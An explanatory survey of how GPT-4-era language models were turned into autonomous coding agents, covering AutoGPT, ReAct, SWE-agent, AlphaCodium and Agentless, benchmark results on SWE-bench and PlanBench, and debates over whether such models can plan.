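# Turning GPT-4-Era Language Models into Autonomous Software Agents

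## What was proposed in 2023 and what a single pass lacks

A large language model is a program that continues text, which lets it answer a question or write code from a description of a function. An autonomous software agent receives a goal, chooses an action such as a web search or a command on a computer, receives the result, and chooses again until it stops or someone stops it. In the spring of 2023, within weeks of OpenAI's release of GPT-4, programmers and commentators began to argue that ordinary software could turn a language model into an agent. This software, which most researchers now call a scaffold and some call a harness, would build the model's prompts, run its commands, return the results and decide when to stop. They argued that GPT-4 would manage jobs it could not do in a single answer if it could plan, act, criticise and revise its work, and if it had a longer memory and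 could read images.

This claim compares two ways of using the same model, so experiments can test it. The baseline is a single pass, in which the model generates one answer from one prompt without using tools, running tests or revising. The alternative is an agent, which is the same model run in the loop just described.

### One token after another

Language models read and write tokens, which are words or pieces of words; 1,000 tokens make roughly 750 English words. At each step the model takes all the text so far and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The software picks one, appends it, and runs the model again. This procedure never revises earlier tokens, so mistakes remain in the input for every later token. A model writing a 60-line program fixes the data structure in line 5 before it has written the loop in line 40 that may need a different one. It can point out the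 mistake later in its output, but it can't change line 5 or run the program to check it.

Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, put the usual worry about this into numbers. Suppose that only one response is correct and that each token has a chance ε of being wrong. A response of L tokens is then entirely right with probability

$$(1-\epsilon)^{L}$$

If ε is 0.01, the chance of at least one wrong token exceeds 0.86 after 200 tokens, the length of a short function. The formula overstates the risk in real programming, where many different programs are correct and an odd variable name does no harm, but one wrong index can still break a whole file.

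The best-known evidence about GPT-4 itself comes from *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence* (Bubeck et al., 2023), by a Microsoft team with early access to the model. The team asked for a short poem whose last line repeats the words of the first in reverse order. GPT-4 opened with an ordinary sentence, so the reversed line at the end was gibberish. To write such a poem, a writer has to think of the last line before settling on the first. The team also asked GPT-4 to calculate sums of two products, such as 7 × 4 + 8 × 8, without writing out intermediate steps. It got 58% right with numbers from 0 to 9 and none with numbers from 99 to 199. When told to write out the steps first, it got 90% right with numbers up to 200.

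A model can do some planning in a single pass if it writes out the steps before the answer. But it cannot run the answer in that pass, find out that it is wrong and replace it.

A wrapper could supply that. Bachmann and Nagarajan note that if the model's token-by-token choices are mostly good, a program that checks for an error, backs up and tries something else may recover the right answer. But they also built a task in which the problem arises during training. Several paths lead out from the central node of a graph, and the model must list the nodes on the path to a given endpoint. During training, the model sees the correct earlier nodes as it learns to predict the next one. After the first step it can therefore succeed by looking up a single connection, and it never learns to work out which path to take. With 200,000 training examples, models including GPT-2 Large reached the goal about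 as often as if they had picked a path at random. The same models learned the task well when trained to write the path backwards from the goal.

Bachmann and Nagarajan conclude that no wrapper can extract a plan the model never learned. That seems right, though a wrapper could still find the answer by search. With five paths, a checker that compared the last node with the goal and asked again after each mismatch would need about five tries on average. This becomes impractical as the options multiply. The models were far smaller than GPT-4 and the task was artificial, so the experiment shows that such failures can happen, but not how often they limit a large model writing software.

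### What GPT-4 offered, and where it stands now

OpenAI's March 2023 release post, *GPT-4*, describes a base model trained to predict the next word, then trained further on human feedback to steer it towards what users want. OpenAI warned that GPT-4 could be confidently wrong and did not take care to double-check its work. In a passage on grading model answers, OpenAI also called it "surprisingly capable of checking its own work". Much of the hope for self-critique, in which a model assesses its own output without outside evidence, depends on the model being able to check its work in the situations where it is confidently wrong.

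The standard version of GPT-4 had a context window, the maximum amount of text a model can take into account at once, of 8,192 tokens. OpenAI gave limited access to a version with 32,768 tokens, or about 50 pages. It also announced image input, but only as a research preview with a single partner. Anyone who built an agent that spring therefore had a short context window and no image input. They paid $0.03 per 1,000 prompt tokens and $0.06 per 1,000 output tokens. Resending a nearly full 8,192-token prompt at every step cost about $0.25 per step, or about $12 for fifty steps, excluding output.

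Later models loosened these limits. "GPT-4-era" here covers general language models released from March 2023, when GPT-4 came out, until September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, trained to work through a problem at length before answering. GPT-4-era models include GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro.

GPT-4 is no longer generally available. OpenAI replaced it in the ChatGPT app in 2025 but kept it in the API, which other programs use to call a model. OpenAI's retirement schedule, *Deprecations*, lists the original March 2023 snapshot as closed on 26 March 2026 and the remaining GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo models as due to close on 23 October 2026. The 32,768-token version closed earlier, on 6 June 2025, according to a table that a user compiled in the developer-forum thread *Deprecation notice*. A later OpenAI list, with notices as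 recent as 10 November 2026, no longer includes GPT-4 among the models awaiting shutdown, so the October removal appears to have gone ahead. The last GPT-4o snapshots on that list close on 14 January 2027. OpenAI may still sell dedicated capacity on a retired model in some cases, but most researchers can no longer rerun the original GPT-4 experiments and have to rely on the published results.

### AutoGPT and BabyAGI

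The first public attempts at autonomous agents included AutoGPT, which the game designer Toran Bruce Richards released on 30 March 2023, and BabyAGI, which appeared at about the same time. AutoGPT soon topped the list of trending projects on the code-sharing site GitHub. A venture capitalist had the idea for BabyAGI and got GPT-4 to write the code.

BabyAGI keeps a task list. The user provides an objective and a first task. One call to the model carries out the top task, a second proposes new tasks based on the result, and a third reorders the list by priority. The cycle then repeats. In the first version, the model "carried out" a task only by writing text about it, so the loop brought in no outside facts.

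*Exploring Autonomous Agents*, a 2023 article by Dan Chen for the venture firm Sequoia Capital, draws on AutoGPT's code to describe the cycle through which it acts. The program assembles a prompt from the user's goal, a list of permitted commands and as much of the agent's earlier reasoning and actions as the token limit allows. GPT-4 replies in a fixed format with its reasoning and one command. The program then calls the model again, with a special prompt, to assess whether the proposed action is good or bad and why. It waits for the user's input before repeating the cycle, so the early AutoGPT is less autonomous than its reputation suggests.

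AI researcher Lilian Weng's June 2023 survey *LLM-powered Autonomous Agents* reproduces AutoGPT's standing instructions, in which the criticism is instead one field in the same reply as the plan and the command. The two accounts may reflect different versions of a fast-changing project. In both, GPT-4 criticises its own output before the program acts on it. The instructions list 20 commands, including searching Google, writing and reading files, writing tests and running Python programs. They also tell the model that its short-term memory holds about 4,000 words and that it should save important information to files immediately.

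Chen asked an agent to plan his daughter's birthday party, and it began by trying to open a file called "daughter_preferences.txt", which did not exist. A critic that reads only the proposed command may well approve it, but running the command immediately shows that the file is missing. Yet error messages did not always help. Chen reported that agents got stuck when a site refused to let them read a tweet, because they failed to infer that logging in might help. Weng likewise found that models struggled to adjust a plan after an unexpected error. They also broke the required reply format so often that much of AutoGPT's code dealt with parsing.

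### The optimists and the sceptics

In his April 2023 LessWrong forum post *Agentized LLMs will change the alignment landscape*, Seth Herd was optimistic about what such loops could do. He thought it very likely that they would "dramatically enhance the effective intelligence of the core LLM" by letting it keep a goal in view, reflect on its own reasoning, and remember what it had already done, all of which he took to be central to human thought. He granted that the existing programs were limited and error-prone. But people had built them in days, so he expected them to be easy to improve, and he predicted an internet full of such bots within a year.

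Several readers who had tried the programs were less impressed. One could not get either AutoGPT or BabyAGI to write a series of blog posts from a list without drifting off topic. GPT-4 had seemed far more coherent in ordinary chat, and this reader suspected that the user's constant small corrections had contributed more to that coherence than anyone noticed. If so, removing the user also removes that feedback, and the model's self-criticism has to replace it.

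Another reader drew the stronger conclusion that AutoGPT's failure counted against the whole approach, because if GPT-4 had the underlying ability to find its way through a long task, even a crude wrapper should bring it out. Someone who had experimented with getting ChatGPT to run long games of Dungeons & Dragons objected that details matter a great deal. In those experiments, using a second model to continually prune the conversation record worked much better than letting old text drop out. This disagreement matters most for the 2023 proposal because it is about whether progress has to wait for better models or a good engineer can get much more out of the same one.

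In *On AutoGPT*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with the critics that AutoGPT had so far accomplished almost nothing. He wrote that it got caught in loops, lost focus and left jobs half done, and that the favourable reports were mostly about tasks such as market research, which GPT-4 or Bing could do anyway. Like Herd, though, he expected large improvements, because nobody had yet tried the obvious fixes. He thought that trying them would show which failures came from the model and which from the scaffold.

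*GPT-4 Can't Reason* (August 2023) calls it naive to expect general language models to plan with any success, partly because planning is PSPACE-complete even under simple assumptions, meaning that no known method solves every case quickly. But that argument would also rule out planning by people, who plan well enough by avoiding the worst cases. The paper's evidence on arithmetic is harder to dismiss. GPT-4 made mistakes when adding and multiplying numbers it had just picked at random, so it could not have relied on memorised sums. However, this is also the weakness that an agent can most easily get round, by running a calculator.

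### Keeping score

Researchers needed tasks that a machine can grade, since anecdotes could not settle the argument. Programming provides such tasks because a program either passes its tests or fails.

The usual measure is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled programs passes all the tests. If each attempt at a problem succeeds independently with probability p, this is 1 − (1 − p)^k. Since nobody knows p, Mark Chen and colleagues at OpenAI (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, estimate pass@k from a larger batch. They draw n programs for each problem, count the number c that pass, and average over all problems:

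$$\text{pass@}k = \mathbb{E}_{\text{problems}}\left[1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}\right]$$

The fraction is the share of all possible selections of k programs that contain no passing program. If 3 programs out of 10 pass, pass@1 is 0.30 and pass@5 is 1 − 21/252, or about 0.92. The higher figure overstates the model's usefulness unless a verifier, meaning whatever decides that an answer is acceptable, can identify a working program among the five. Without a verifier, the user's chance of picking a working program is still about 0.30.

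The same OpenAI paper introduced HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems. The model receives the opening line of a function and a description of what it should do, then writes the rest, and hidden tests check the result. A single pass can handle problems of this size, which makes HumanEval convenient for measuring what one extra round of revision adds. But HumanEval has been public since July 2021, and most of GPT-4's training data ends in September 2021, so that data may include some of the problems.

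SWE-bench, which Jimenez and colleagues published in 2023, is much closer to a programmer's daily work. It contains 2,294 real issues, mostly bug reports and feature requests, from 12 open-source Python projects. The model gets the text of the issue and the project's code, which is usually far too long for GPT-4's context window, and must change the code to resolve the issue. The graders then run tests that the model does not see. Some of these tests failed before the project's developers fixed the issue, and others already passed and must still pass. The scaffold matters in this benchmark, and SWE-agent, a scaffold from 2024, resolved about 12.5% of the issues with GPT-4 Turbo.

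Many later results use SWE-bench Verified, 500 of these issues that human developers screened for OpenAI in 2024. Epoch AI (2026) reports in *SWE-bench Verified* that OpenAI stopped using the benchmark in February 2026, after auditing 138 problems that models often failed and finding that at least 59.4% of them had tests that reject correct solutions. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training, so a higher score no longer showed greater skill at programming. Faulty tests lower a model's score with and without a scaffold, so they probably distort comparisons of the same model on the same problems less than they distort absolute scores.

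## How a text generator becomes an agent that acts

A language model produces only text, so a command it writes has no effect until another program runs it. In October 2022, *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) proposed a loop in which a model writes down its reasoning, takes an action, and reads the result before continuing. AutoGPT supplied a program to run a model's commands in March 2023, using the same basic arrangement. Many coding agents have since used some version of this loop.

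### The loop

At each step t the model receives the record of everything that has happened so far, which Yao and colleagues call the context:

$$c_t = (o_1, a_1, \ldots, o_{t-1}, a_{t-1}, o_t)$$

Each a is an action, such as a search, and each o is an observation, the text that comes back. ReAct widens the set of permitted actions from A to A ∪ L, where L contains every possible piece of language. An action from L, called a "thought", changes nothing outside the context and returns no observation, but the model can read it at later steps. In a thought, the model can split a goal into parts, pick out the useful sentence in a search result, or note that a plan has failed.

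Yang, Jimenez and colleagues (2024), in *SWE-agent*, used this loop to repair software. Slightly simplified, their scaffold works like this:

```
context = instructions + worked example + issue
while money remains:
    reply = model(context)
    if reply is not one thought and one command:
        context = context + reply + format error
        continue
    thought, command = split(reply)
    if command is "submit":
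        break
    output = run(command)
    context = context + thought + command + output
return the changes to the files
```

The call to the model takes up one line, and ordinary code, the scaffold, does the rest. The model writes the thought, chooses the command and decides when to submit. The scaffold determines which commands exist, how much of their output the model sees, and when to end the run. If a run reached the cost limit of $4 per issue, the scaffold submitted whatever edits existed. Three malformed replies in a row also ended a run. To save space, the scaffold shortened every output except the five most recent to a one-line note.

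Each call to the model is still a single pass with the same limits as before. But the program is now in a file instead of in the model's reply, so if a test fails, the next command can change the faulty line.

### What the loop added in the ReAct experiments

Yao and colleagues tested the loop mainly on PaLM-540B, a Google model older than GPT-4. In the main experiments, they put a few worked examples written by people into the prompt and did not train the model further. For factual questions, the model could take three actions: fetch the first five sentences of a Wikipedia page, find the next sentence on that page containing a given string, or give the final answer.

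The loop did not always beat a single pass. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that need facts from two or more Wikipedia passages, the model answered 27.4% correctly with the loop, 29.4% when it wrote out its reasoning in a single pass without Wikipedia, and 28.7% when it answered straight away. On FEVER, where the model judges whether Wikipedia supports or refutes a claim, it scored 60.9% with the loop and 56.3% with written-out reasoning alone.

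To find out why, the team read 200 of the HotpotQA answers, half of them wrong. Access to Wikipedia largely stopped the model from making things up. Invented facts or reasoning accounted for 56% of the single-pass failures and none of the loop's. But the model could also get stuck in the loop. Reasoning errors made up 47% of the loop's failures, against 16% for the single pass, and the model often repeated the same thought and action. Another 23% of the loop's failures followed searches that found nothing useful. Yao and colleagues got their best HotpotQA score, 35.1%, from a hybrid that ran the loop first and, if it didn't finish within seven steps, switched to single-pass reasoning with a majority vote over several answers.

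Written thoughts made a bigger difference in tasks with many actions. ALFWorld is a text game set in a simulated house, where a job such as examining a sheet of paper under a desk lamp can take more than 50 steps. With the best of six prompts, the model succeeded in 71% of games when it wrote thoughts and 45% when it only acted. When its thoughts could only describe its surroundings and the remaining goal, the best result was 53%. In WebShop, a simulated online shop, thoughts raised the share of purchases that met every requirement from 30.1% to 40.0%, though human experts reached 59.6%.

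*On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) disputes this reading. It attributes success in games like ALFWorld to the close resemblance between the worked examples and the task, and reports that changes as small as swapping in synonyms lowered performance. The objection has some force, since Yao and colleagues wrote separate examples for each of the six types of household task. It explains much less about SWE-agent, where the model saw one worked example, from a different project, and removing it lowered the score only from 18.0% to 16.3%. SWE-agent's ablations, which remove or change one part of the system at a time, leave the thoughts in place, so they don't show how much the thoughts contribute.

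### Two repairs, step by step

Yang and colleagues illustrate the central steps of a repair with `diophantine.py`, a 3,093-line file in the Python algebra library SymPy that solves equations in whole numbers. After the model finds and opens the file, the scaffold displays lines 401 to 409, with line numbers, and states how many lines lie above (400) and below (2,684). Line 404 begins the case for equations of total degree above 3. If all the coefficients equal 1, line 406 labels the equation a general sum of even powers.

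The model first writes that the code also needs to check that all the powers are the same. It then issues the command `edit 404:407`, followed by the new text and an end-of-edit marker. The new text adds the missing condition to line 404 and leaves the other lines unchanged. The scaffold replaces the lines and displays that part of the file again, so the model's next prompt contains the updated code.

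A complete run from the same paper shows how the model first finds the right place. The issue concerned `requests`, a Python library for fetching web pages. If a program passed the word GET as raw bytes, which Python writes as `b'GET'`, the library turned it into text that included the b and the quotation marks. Servers then returned a "not found" error.

The issue included the filename `sessions.py`, so GPT-4 Turbo began with `find_file "sessions.py"`, which returned two files. The model wrote in its next thought that one was probably a by-product of building the library, and it opened the other. The scaffold displayed the first 100 of 671 lines, which did not include the faulty call. The model then searched the file for `builtin_str`, found it on line 428, and ran `goto 428` to display the surrounding code. It replaced that line with four lines that first convert bytes to ordinary text.

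It then created a short script that sent a request with `b'GET'`, ran it, and received status code 200, meaning success. It deleted the script and submitted the change. The repair took ten commands and passed the hidden tests.

The check in this run was weaker than it looks because the model wrote the script only after the repair, although its first thought was to reproduce the bug. It had no failing run to compare against, so the 200 alone could not show that the edit had fixed the bug. In large shared codebases such as SymPy and `requests`, a working fix can also be clumsy. The `requests` developers had fixed the bug by calling an existing function that did the same conversion. The file already imported that function on line 21 of the extract the model had opened.

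### One model in three set-ups

In the single-pass baseline, a keyword-ranking program called BM25 picked files that matched the issue's text. The model read them and wrote its changes directly. GPT-4 Turbo solved 1.31% of SWE-bench this way, or about 30 of the 2,294 issues. Working as an agent in SWE-agent, it solved 12.47%, or 286 issues.

Yang and colleagues also tested an intermediate version on SWE-bench Lite, a subset of 300 issues that are mostly self-contained bug fixes. This agent had the loop but only the standard Linux shell, where users type commands such as `ls` and `grep`. The costs are averages over the issues each setup solved.

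| Set-up on SWE-bench Lite | GPT-4 Turbo | Cost | Claude 3 Opus | Cost |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Single pass with retrieved files | 2.67% | $0.13 | 4.33% | $0.25 |
| Agent with a plain shell | 11.00% | $1.46 | – | – |
| SWE-agent | 18.00% | $1.67 | 13.00% | $2.18 |

With GPT-4 Turbo, a loop and a plain shell added about 8 points. SWE-agent's commands, which were designed for the model, added another 7.0 points when both SWE-agent and the shell agent had a worked example. The SWE-agent paper's introduction reports a larger gain over the shell, 10.7 points, because the shell agent in that comparison had no worked example.

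On both Lite and the full benchmark, Claude 3 Opus did better than GPT-4 Turbo in a single pass but worse as an agent. This may be partly because the team developed the commands for GPT-4 Turbo. Still, it suggests that a model's single-pass results don't reliably predict how well it will work as an agent.

Moving from a single pass to an agent changes several things at once. The agent could open any file in the project, whereas the single-pass model depended on what BM25 had retrieved. This clearly helped the agent find the right files to change. Yang and colleagues scored the overlap between the files each system changed and the files the developers changed, with 100% being a perfect match. SWE-agent with GPT-4 Turbo scored 59%, and the best single-pass system, which used Claude 3 Opus, scored 45%. The agent could also run code, and its instructions contained tips that the team had written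 after studying failed runs. For example, they told the model to reproduce the bug first and warned that a command that failed once would fail again unless the model changed it. Some of the agent's apparent skill therefore comes from the team's own debugging experience.

File access can't be the whole explanation, though. HumanEvalFix consists of short, buggy programs, each in a single file, so there is nothing to search for. SWE-agent with GPT-4 Turbo repaired 87.7% of the Python programs, while GPT-4 alone had repaired 47.0% in earlier work. The two models are not identical, so this comparison is rougher than the one on SWE-bench, but the gap is very large.

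On Lite, each issue the agent solved also cost about 13 times as much as one solved in a single pass with GPT-4 Turbo, and about 9 times as much with Claude 3 Opus. These figures exclude failed runs, which tended to be longer. Unsuccessful runs that ended before the spending limit cost $2.52 on average, and runs that hit the limit cost about $4. From these figures, I estimate that the full benchmark cost roughly $6,400 with GPT-4 Turbo, or $22 for each issue solved. A single pass on every issue at $0.13 would cost about $300, or $10 for each issue solved. Because the single-pass model was not given the same budget for further attempts, the comparison does not show how much of the gain came from the loop and how much from the larger budget.

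### Commands designed for a model

The comparison between the two agents is cleaner, because both used a loop and their costs were similar. Yang and colleagues started from the idea that people and models need different tools. A person skims past irrelevant output, but a model has to process every token of it. The standard command for displaying a file prints all of it. The usual shell command for changing text, `sed`, doesn't show the result and is awkward for multi-line edits.

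SWE-agent kept the shell and added about ten commands. One searches for a file name, one for a string across a directory, and one for a string within a single file. These three return a short list of matches, but if there are more than 50, they return only a message to narrow the search. Other commands open a file in a window of 100 numbered lines and move that window. The `edit` command takes a first line, a last line and the replacement text, then automatically displays the result.

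The team measured what each choice was worth by changing one at a time, again with GPT-4 Turbo on the 300 Lite issues:

| Interface | Issues solved |
|---|---:|
| Full SWE-agent | 18.0% |
| No syntax check on edits | 15.0% |
| No `edit` command | 10.3% |
| No search commands | 15.7% |
| Search results shown one at a time | 12.0% |
| Window of 30 lines | 14.3% |
| Whole file shown at once | 12.7% |

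Six runs of the full version scored between 17.3% and 18.7%, so most of these drops are too large to be chance variation between runs. The smallest drop, from removing the search commands, amounts to seven issues. Without `edit`, the agent did slightly worse than the plain shell agent, even though it still had the special search commands and the file window. Most of the new interface's benefit seems to have depended on making edits easy.

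More surprisingly, the agent did worse with one-at-a-time search than with no special search at all. The one-at-a-time version had commands for the next and previous match, as many text editors do. That design suits people, but the model tended to step through every match until it had used up its budget or its context window.

### Bad edits and how the model recovered

A misplaced indent can stop a Python program from running, and models often got indentation or line numbers wrong. So after each edit, SWE-agent runs flake8, a program that finds errors in Python code without executing it. It checks only for serious problems such as broken syntax, bad indentation and undefined names. If the edit introduces one, SWE-agent undoes the edit and sends the model the error, the edited code and the original code.

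During development, the model sometimes misdiagnosed its mistake when that message left out the type of error. When the message left out the failed version, the model more often repeated the same command. When it left out the original, the model had to look back several steps and sometimes worked from an outdated copy.

The check also blocks some sensible edits. For example, if the model removes a parameter from the top line of a function that still uses it further down, the name becomes undefined and the scaffold rejects the edit. The model has to remove the later uses first or make all the changes in one edit, which may be hard if the function is longer than the window. Yang and colleagues accepted this trade-off, and the three-point gain suggests it was worth it for GPT-4 Turbo.

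Failed edits were still common. On the full benchmark, 1,185 of the 2,294 runs (51.7%) had at least one. An attempted edit had a 90.5% chance of eventually succeeding, but the chance fell to 57.2% after one failure and kept falling with further failures. Part of this drop may reflect difficulty, since hard edits are more likely to fail repeatedly. Across all runs, the model recovered from 810 streaks of failed edits and gave up on 555. It recovered more often in runs that solved their issue, from 104 of 135 streaks.

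Error messages therefore help, but GPT-4 Turbo did not use them reliably. In one failed SymPy run, it guessed several file names before searching for the definition of the class it needed, which was in a 3,389-line file. It then scrolled down 21 times in a row, with nearly identical thoughts for most of them, until it reached its spending limit. A syntax check cannot catch this because scrolling is a valid command. Yao and colleagues had seen the same kind of repetition with PaLM two years earlier.

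Yang and colleagues had GPT-4o sort 248 unsuccessful Lite runs by cause. It attributed 23.4% to unrecovered edit failures and 52.0% to fixes that were wrong or too narrow. Its labels matched the team's own on 87% of the runs compared, but there were only 15 of these. If the proportions are about right, they bear on the 2023 argument over whether AutoGPT's failures came from the model or from the scaffold. Better engineering raised the same model's score from 11% to 18%, but in about half of the remaining failures the model found a plausible place to make a repair and then wrote the wrong one.

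Yang and colleagues suspected that a larger budget would add little, because successful runs took a median of 12 steps and 93% of them ended before reaching the $4 limit, which typically allowed 30 to 40 steps.

Later evaluations allow much longer runs. *CrossSWE* (2026), which tests changes that span several projects, gives models such as GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 up to 300 steps and $10 per run. Its scaffold, mini-SWE-agent, replaces the special commands with the plain shell. *ProgramBench* (2026) uses the same scaffold, with one shell command per turn, because custom tools might favour some models over others. This does not show that such tools are no longer useful. Developers have also used the older tools for training. *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a model trained in a ReAct-style loop with SWE-agent's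 search and edit commands. *SWE-MILE* (2026) notes that other scaffolds replace the open-ended loop with a fixed sequence of finding the fault, repairing it and checking the result.

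## Planning the work

SWE-agent lets the model choose one command at a time. A scaffold can also work from a plan, a list of steps for completing the job. Designs differ mainly in who writes the plan and whether it can change after work begins.

### One task, three designs

Suppose someone wants a Python program that prints the average of the `price` column in a data file. The column's name begins with a stray space, so code that looks for `price` finds nothing.

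In the plan-first design, the model writes the whole plan before it sees the file: load the data, select `price`, compute the average, print it. The scaffold then has the model write and run code for each step in turn. The second step fails, and the run ends without an answer because no later step deals with column names. But this design needs few calls to the model, and a person can read the plan before any code runs.

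If the scaffold prompts the model for a new plan after every result, the model can respond to the error by adding a step that prints the column names. It then sees the space in the name and corrects the code. BabyAGI revised its task list in this way, and ReAct's thoughts serve the same purpose less formally. Replanning can require an extra call at each step, and it works only if the model interprets the error correctly. If the model keeps using `price`, it will keep getting the same error.

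The scaffold's designer can instead fix the sequence in advance. Every task might go through the same four stages: show the model the first lines of the file, ask for a program, run it, and allow up to three repairs. The model does the work within each stage but can't add, skip or reorder stages. The model would probably spot the stray space in the first stage, but only because the designer knew that data files often contain surprises and included a stage for looking at them.

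### AlphaCodium: a fixed sequence for competition problems

In *Code Generation with AlphaCodium*, Ridnik, Kredo and Friedman (2024) led GPT-4 through a fixed sequence of steps on CodeContests, a set of programming-competition problems. Each problem has a long description with many small conditions, a few visible example tests, and about 200 hidden tests. AlphaCodium first has the model restate the problem in bullet points and explain why each example input gives its output. The model then outlines two or three solutions in words, ranks them, and creates six to eight more tests before writing any code.

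The scaffold runs the code on the example tests and sends any error back for repair, then does the same with the invented tests. Some invented tests are wrong and could lead the model to break a correct program. To limit the damage, the scaffold keeps every test the program has already passed as an "anchor", which later repairs must also pass.

The scores below are pass@5 on the hidden tests. The validation set has 107 problems and the test set 165.

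| Model | Validation: one prompt | Validation: AlphaCodium | Test: one prompt | Test: AlphaCodium |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4 | 19% | 44% | 12% | 29% |
| GPT-3.5 | 15% | 25% | 8% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-33B | 7% | 20% | 12% | 24% |

AlphaCodium more than doubled GPT-4's score on both sets, but each of its programs took 15 to 20 calls to the model. Five programs took about 100 calls, compared with five calls for five direct attempts. A fairer baseline would have given the single prompt 100 attempts and used the example tests to choose among them. However, relying on extra attempts alone can take a lot of computation. AlphaCode, an earlier DeepMind system trained for such problems, generated 100,000 programs per problem and submitted ten of them to reach 28% on the test set.

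Ridnik and colleagues also tried elaborate single prompts and chains of prompts without the run-and-repair cycle, and saw no significant improvement. So the written analysis probably helped mainly by giving the repair stages a better starting point.

### Agentless: repair without an agent

Xia, Deng and colleagues (2024) asked in *Agentless* whether repairing real software requires an agent. Their scaffold, also called Agentless, takes every issue through the same three phases: find the fault, write a repair, and check it.

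To find the fault, Agentless gives the model the issue and a tree of the project's file names, and the model lists suspicious files. A separate search adds files whose contents resemble the issue, and Agentless keeps the top three. The model then gets only the class and function headings from those files and picks the relevant classes and functions. It reads their code and lists the places to edit. Agentless samples this list four times and requests ten patches, or sets of code changes, for each sample.

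To choose among the 40 candidate patches, the model writes tests meant to reproduce the bug, and the scaffold discards any that don't reproduce it on the original code. The scaffold then filters the patches, first with the project's existing tests and then with the most common of the remaining new tests. It submits the patch that occurs most often among those left.

| System on SWE-bench Lite | Model | Issues solved | Average cost |
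|---|---|---:|---:|
| Single pass with retrieved files | GPT-4 Turbo | 2.67% | $0.13 |
| SWE-agent | GPT-4o | 18.33% | $2.53 |
| Agentless | GPT-4o | 32.00% | $0.70 |

Agentless solved 96 of the 300 issues (32%), more than any open-source agent in the comparison. Several closed commercial systems solved more, up to 43%, but most of their developers did not disclose the steps the systems took. OpenAI used Agentless to demonstrate GPT-4o and its first reasoning model, o1, on SWE-bench Verified.

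Some of Agentless's advantage over SWE-agent comes from choosing among 40 patches. When Xia and colleagues picked the most common patch without running any tests, Agentless solved 77 issues. Filtering the patches with the project's existing tests raised this to 81, and adding tests written by the model raised it to 96. But even 77 is well above SWE-agent's 55, and with only four patches per issue, filtered by the tests, Agentless solved 80. With GPT-4o, letting the model choose its next step seems to have done more harm than good.

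A fixed sequence can't return to an earlier step, however. In 18% of issues, Agentless's file search missed at least one file that the developers had changed, and no later stage searches again. Closed-source agents did better than Agentless on issues that gave no clue to the fault's location, where freedom to explore should help most.

The checking phase was also unreliable. For 213 issues, the model produced a test that appeared to reproduce the bug, but only 94 of those tests passed once the developers' fix was applied. Xia and colleagues partly blame issue descriptions that leave out details a test would need. In 30 issues, Agentless generated a correct patch but submitted a different one.

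### The objection that language models cannot plan

Both scaffolds spare the model from planning the whole job, roughly as some critics of GPT-4-era agents would recommend. Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024) argue in *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* that these models know what plans usually look like but can't reliably assemble steps that work together. A chatbot's wedding plan can seem excellent because nobody follows it literally. In their view, enthusiasm for agents like AutoGPT confuses acting with planning, since being able to issue a command does not ensure that a series of commands will reach the goal.

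Their main evidence comes from *PlanBench*, a benchmark by Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues (2022). Its best-known part is Blocksworld, where a hand moves one block at a time to build the required stacks. The prompt states all the rules, such as that the hand can lift only a block with nothing on top of it, and usually includes one solved example. A program then simulates the model's plan and accepts it only if every move is legal and the last one reaches the goal.

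In one PlanBench problem, a red block sits on a blue one and a yellow block sits on an orange one. The goal is to put the orange block on the red one. GPT-4 moved the yellow block to the table, needlessly moved the red block there too, then placed the orange block on the red one. PlanBench accepts this answer because it counts any valid plan as correct.

GPT-4 solved only 206 of 600 planning problems (34.3%), although none had more than five blocks. It correctly predicted the result of a given series of moves 31.8% of the time, and produced a valid new plan after an unexpected change in 48.1% of cases.

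The most damaging test gives the actions and objects misleading names while leaving the logic unchanged. This makes no difference to a conventional planning program, but GPT-4's score fell to 4.3%. Kambhampati and colleagues conclude that models like GPT-4 retrieve plans resembling those in their training data. They also argue that a model can't be reasoning in a principled way if it takes the same time on every token, however hard the problem. This argument is strongest for models that answer immediately, because a model that writes out intermediate work can use more computation on a harder problem.

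### Pairing the model with a checker

As a remedy, Kambhampati and colleagues propose that the model write a candidate plan and external programs check it against the rules. A checker may report only that the plan failed, or it may list every error. The scaffold adds this feedback to the next prompt, and the cycle repeats until a plan passes the checks or the budget runs out.

Giving the model up to 15 rounds of feedback from a reliable checker raised performance to 82% in Blocksworld and 70% in Logistics, a domain about delivering packages by truck and plane. Performance reached only about 10% on the version of Blocksworld with misleading names, because the model rarely proposed a plausible plan. Any plan a reliable checker accepts is guaranteed to obey the rules the checker was given, but the model may never find such a plan.

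Kambhampati and colleagues point out that automated programming already works much like this, with unit tests as one possible checker. But tests cover only some inputs, and the Agentless results show how often a good repair can fail a model-written test. Most software projects also lack the complete rules that the Blocksworld checker has.

The objection also doesn't apply equally to the three designs. A plan-first agent needs its early guesses to be right, but an agent that can undo an edit and try again only needs to notice its mistakes. A correct plan matters much more when an action can't be undone, such as deleting the only copy of a database.

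### Reasoning models on the same tests

These results changed within months with OpenAI's o1. In *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*, Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024) tested its preview version on the same 600 problems. The table shows the number solved without an example in the prompt.

| Model | Blocksworld | Misleading names |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-4 | 210 | 1 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 241 | 1 |
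| GPT-4o | 213 | 0 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 356 | 0 |
| o1-preview | 587 | 317 |

The new model, o1-preview, was still unreliable on harder problems. It solved 23.6% of 110 larger problems that needed at least 20 moves. Given 100 problems altered to make their goals impossible, it recognised this in 27 cases and wrote a full but necessarily wrong plan in 54. It cost $42.12 per 100 problems, against $1.80 for GPT-4, while Fast Downward, a conventional planner, solved all 600 problems in about a quarter of a second each. *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024) therefore proposes using o1 in the checker loop as a better but still fallible source of candidate plans.

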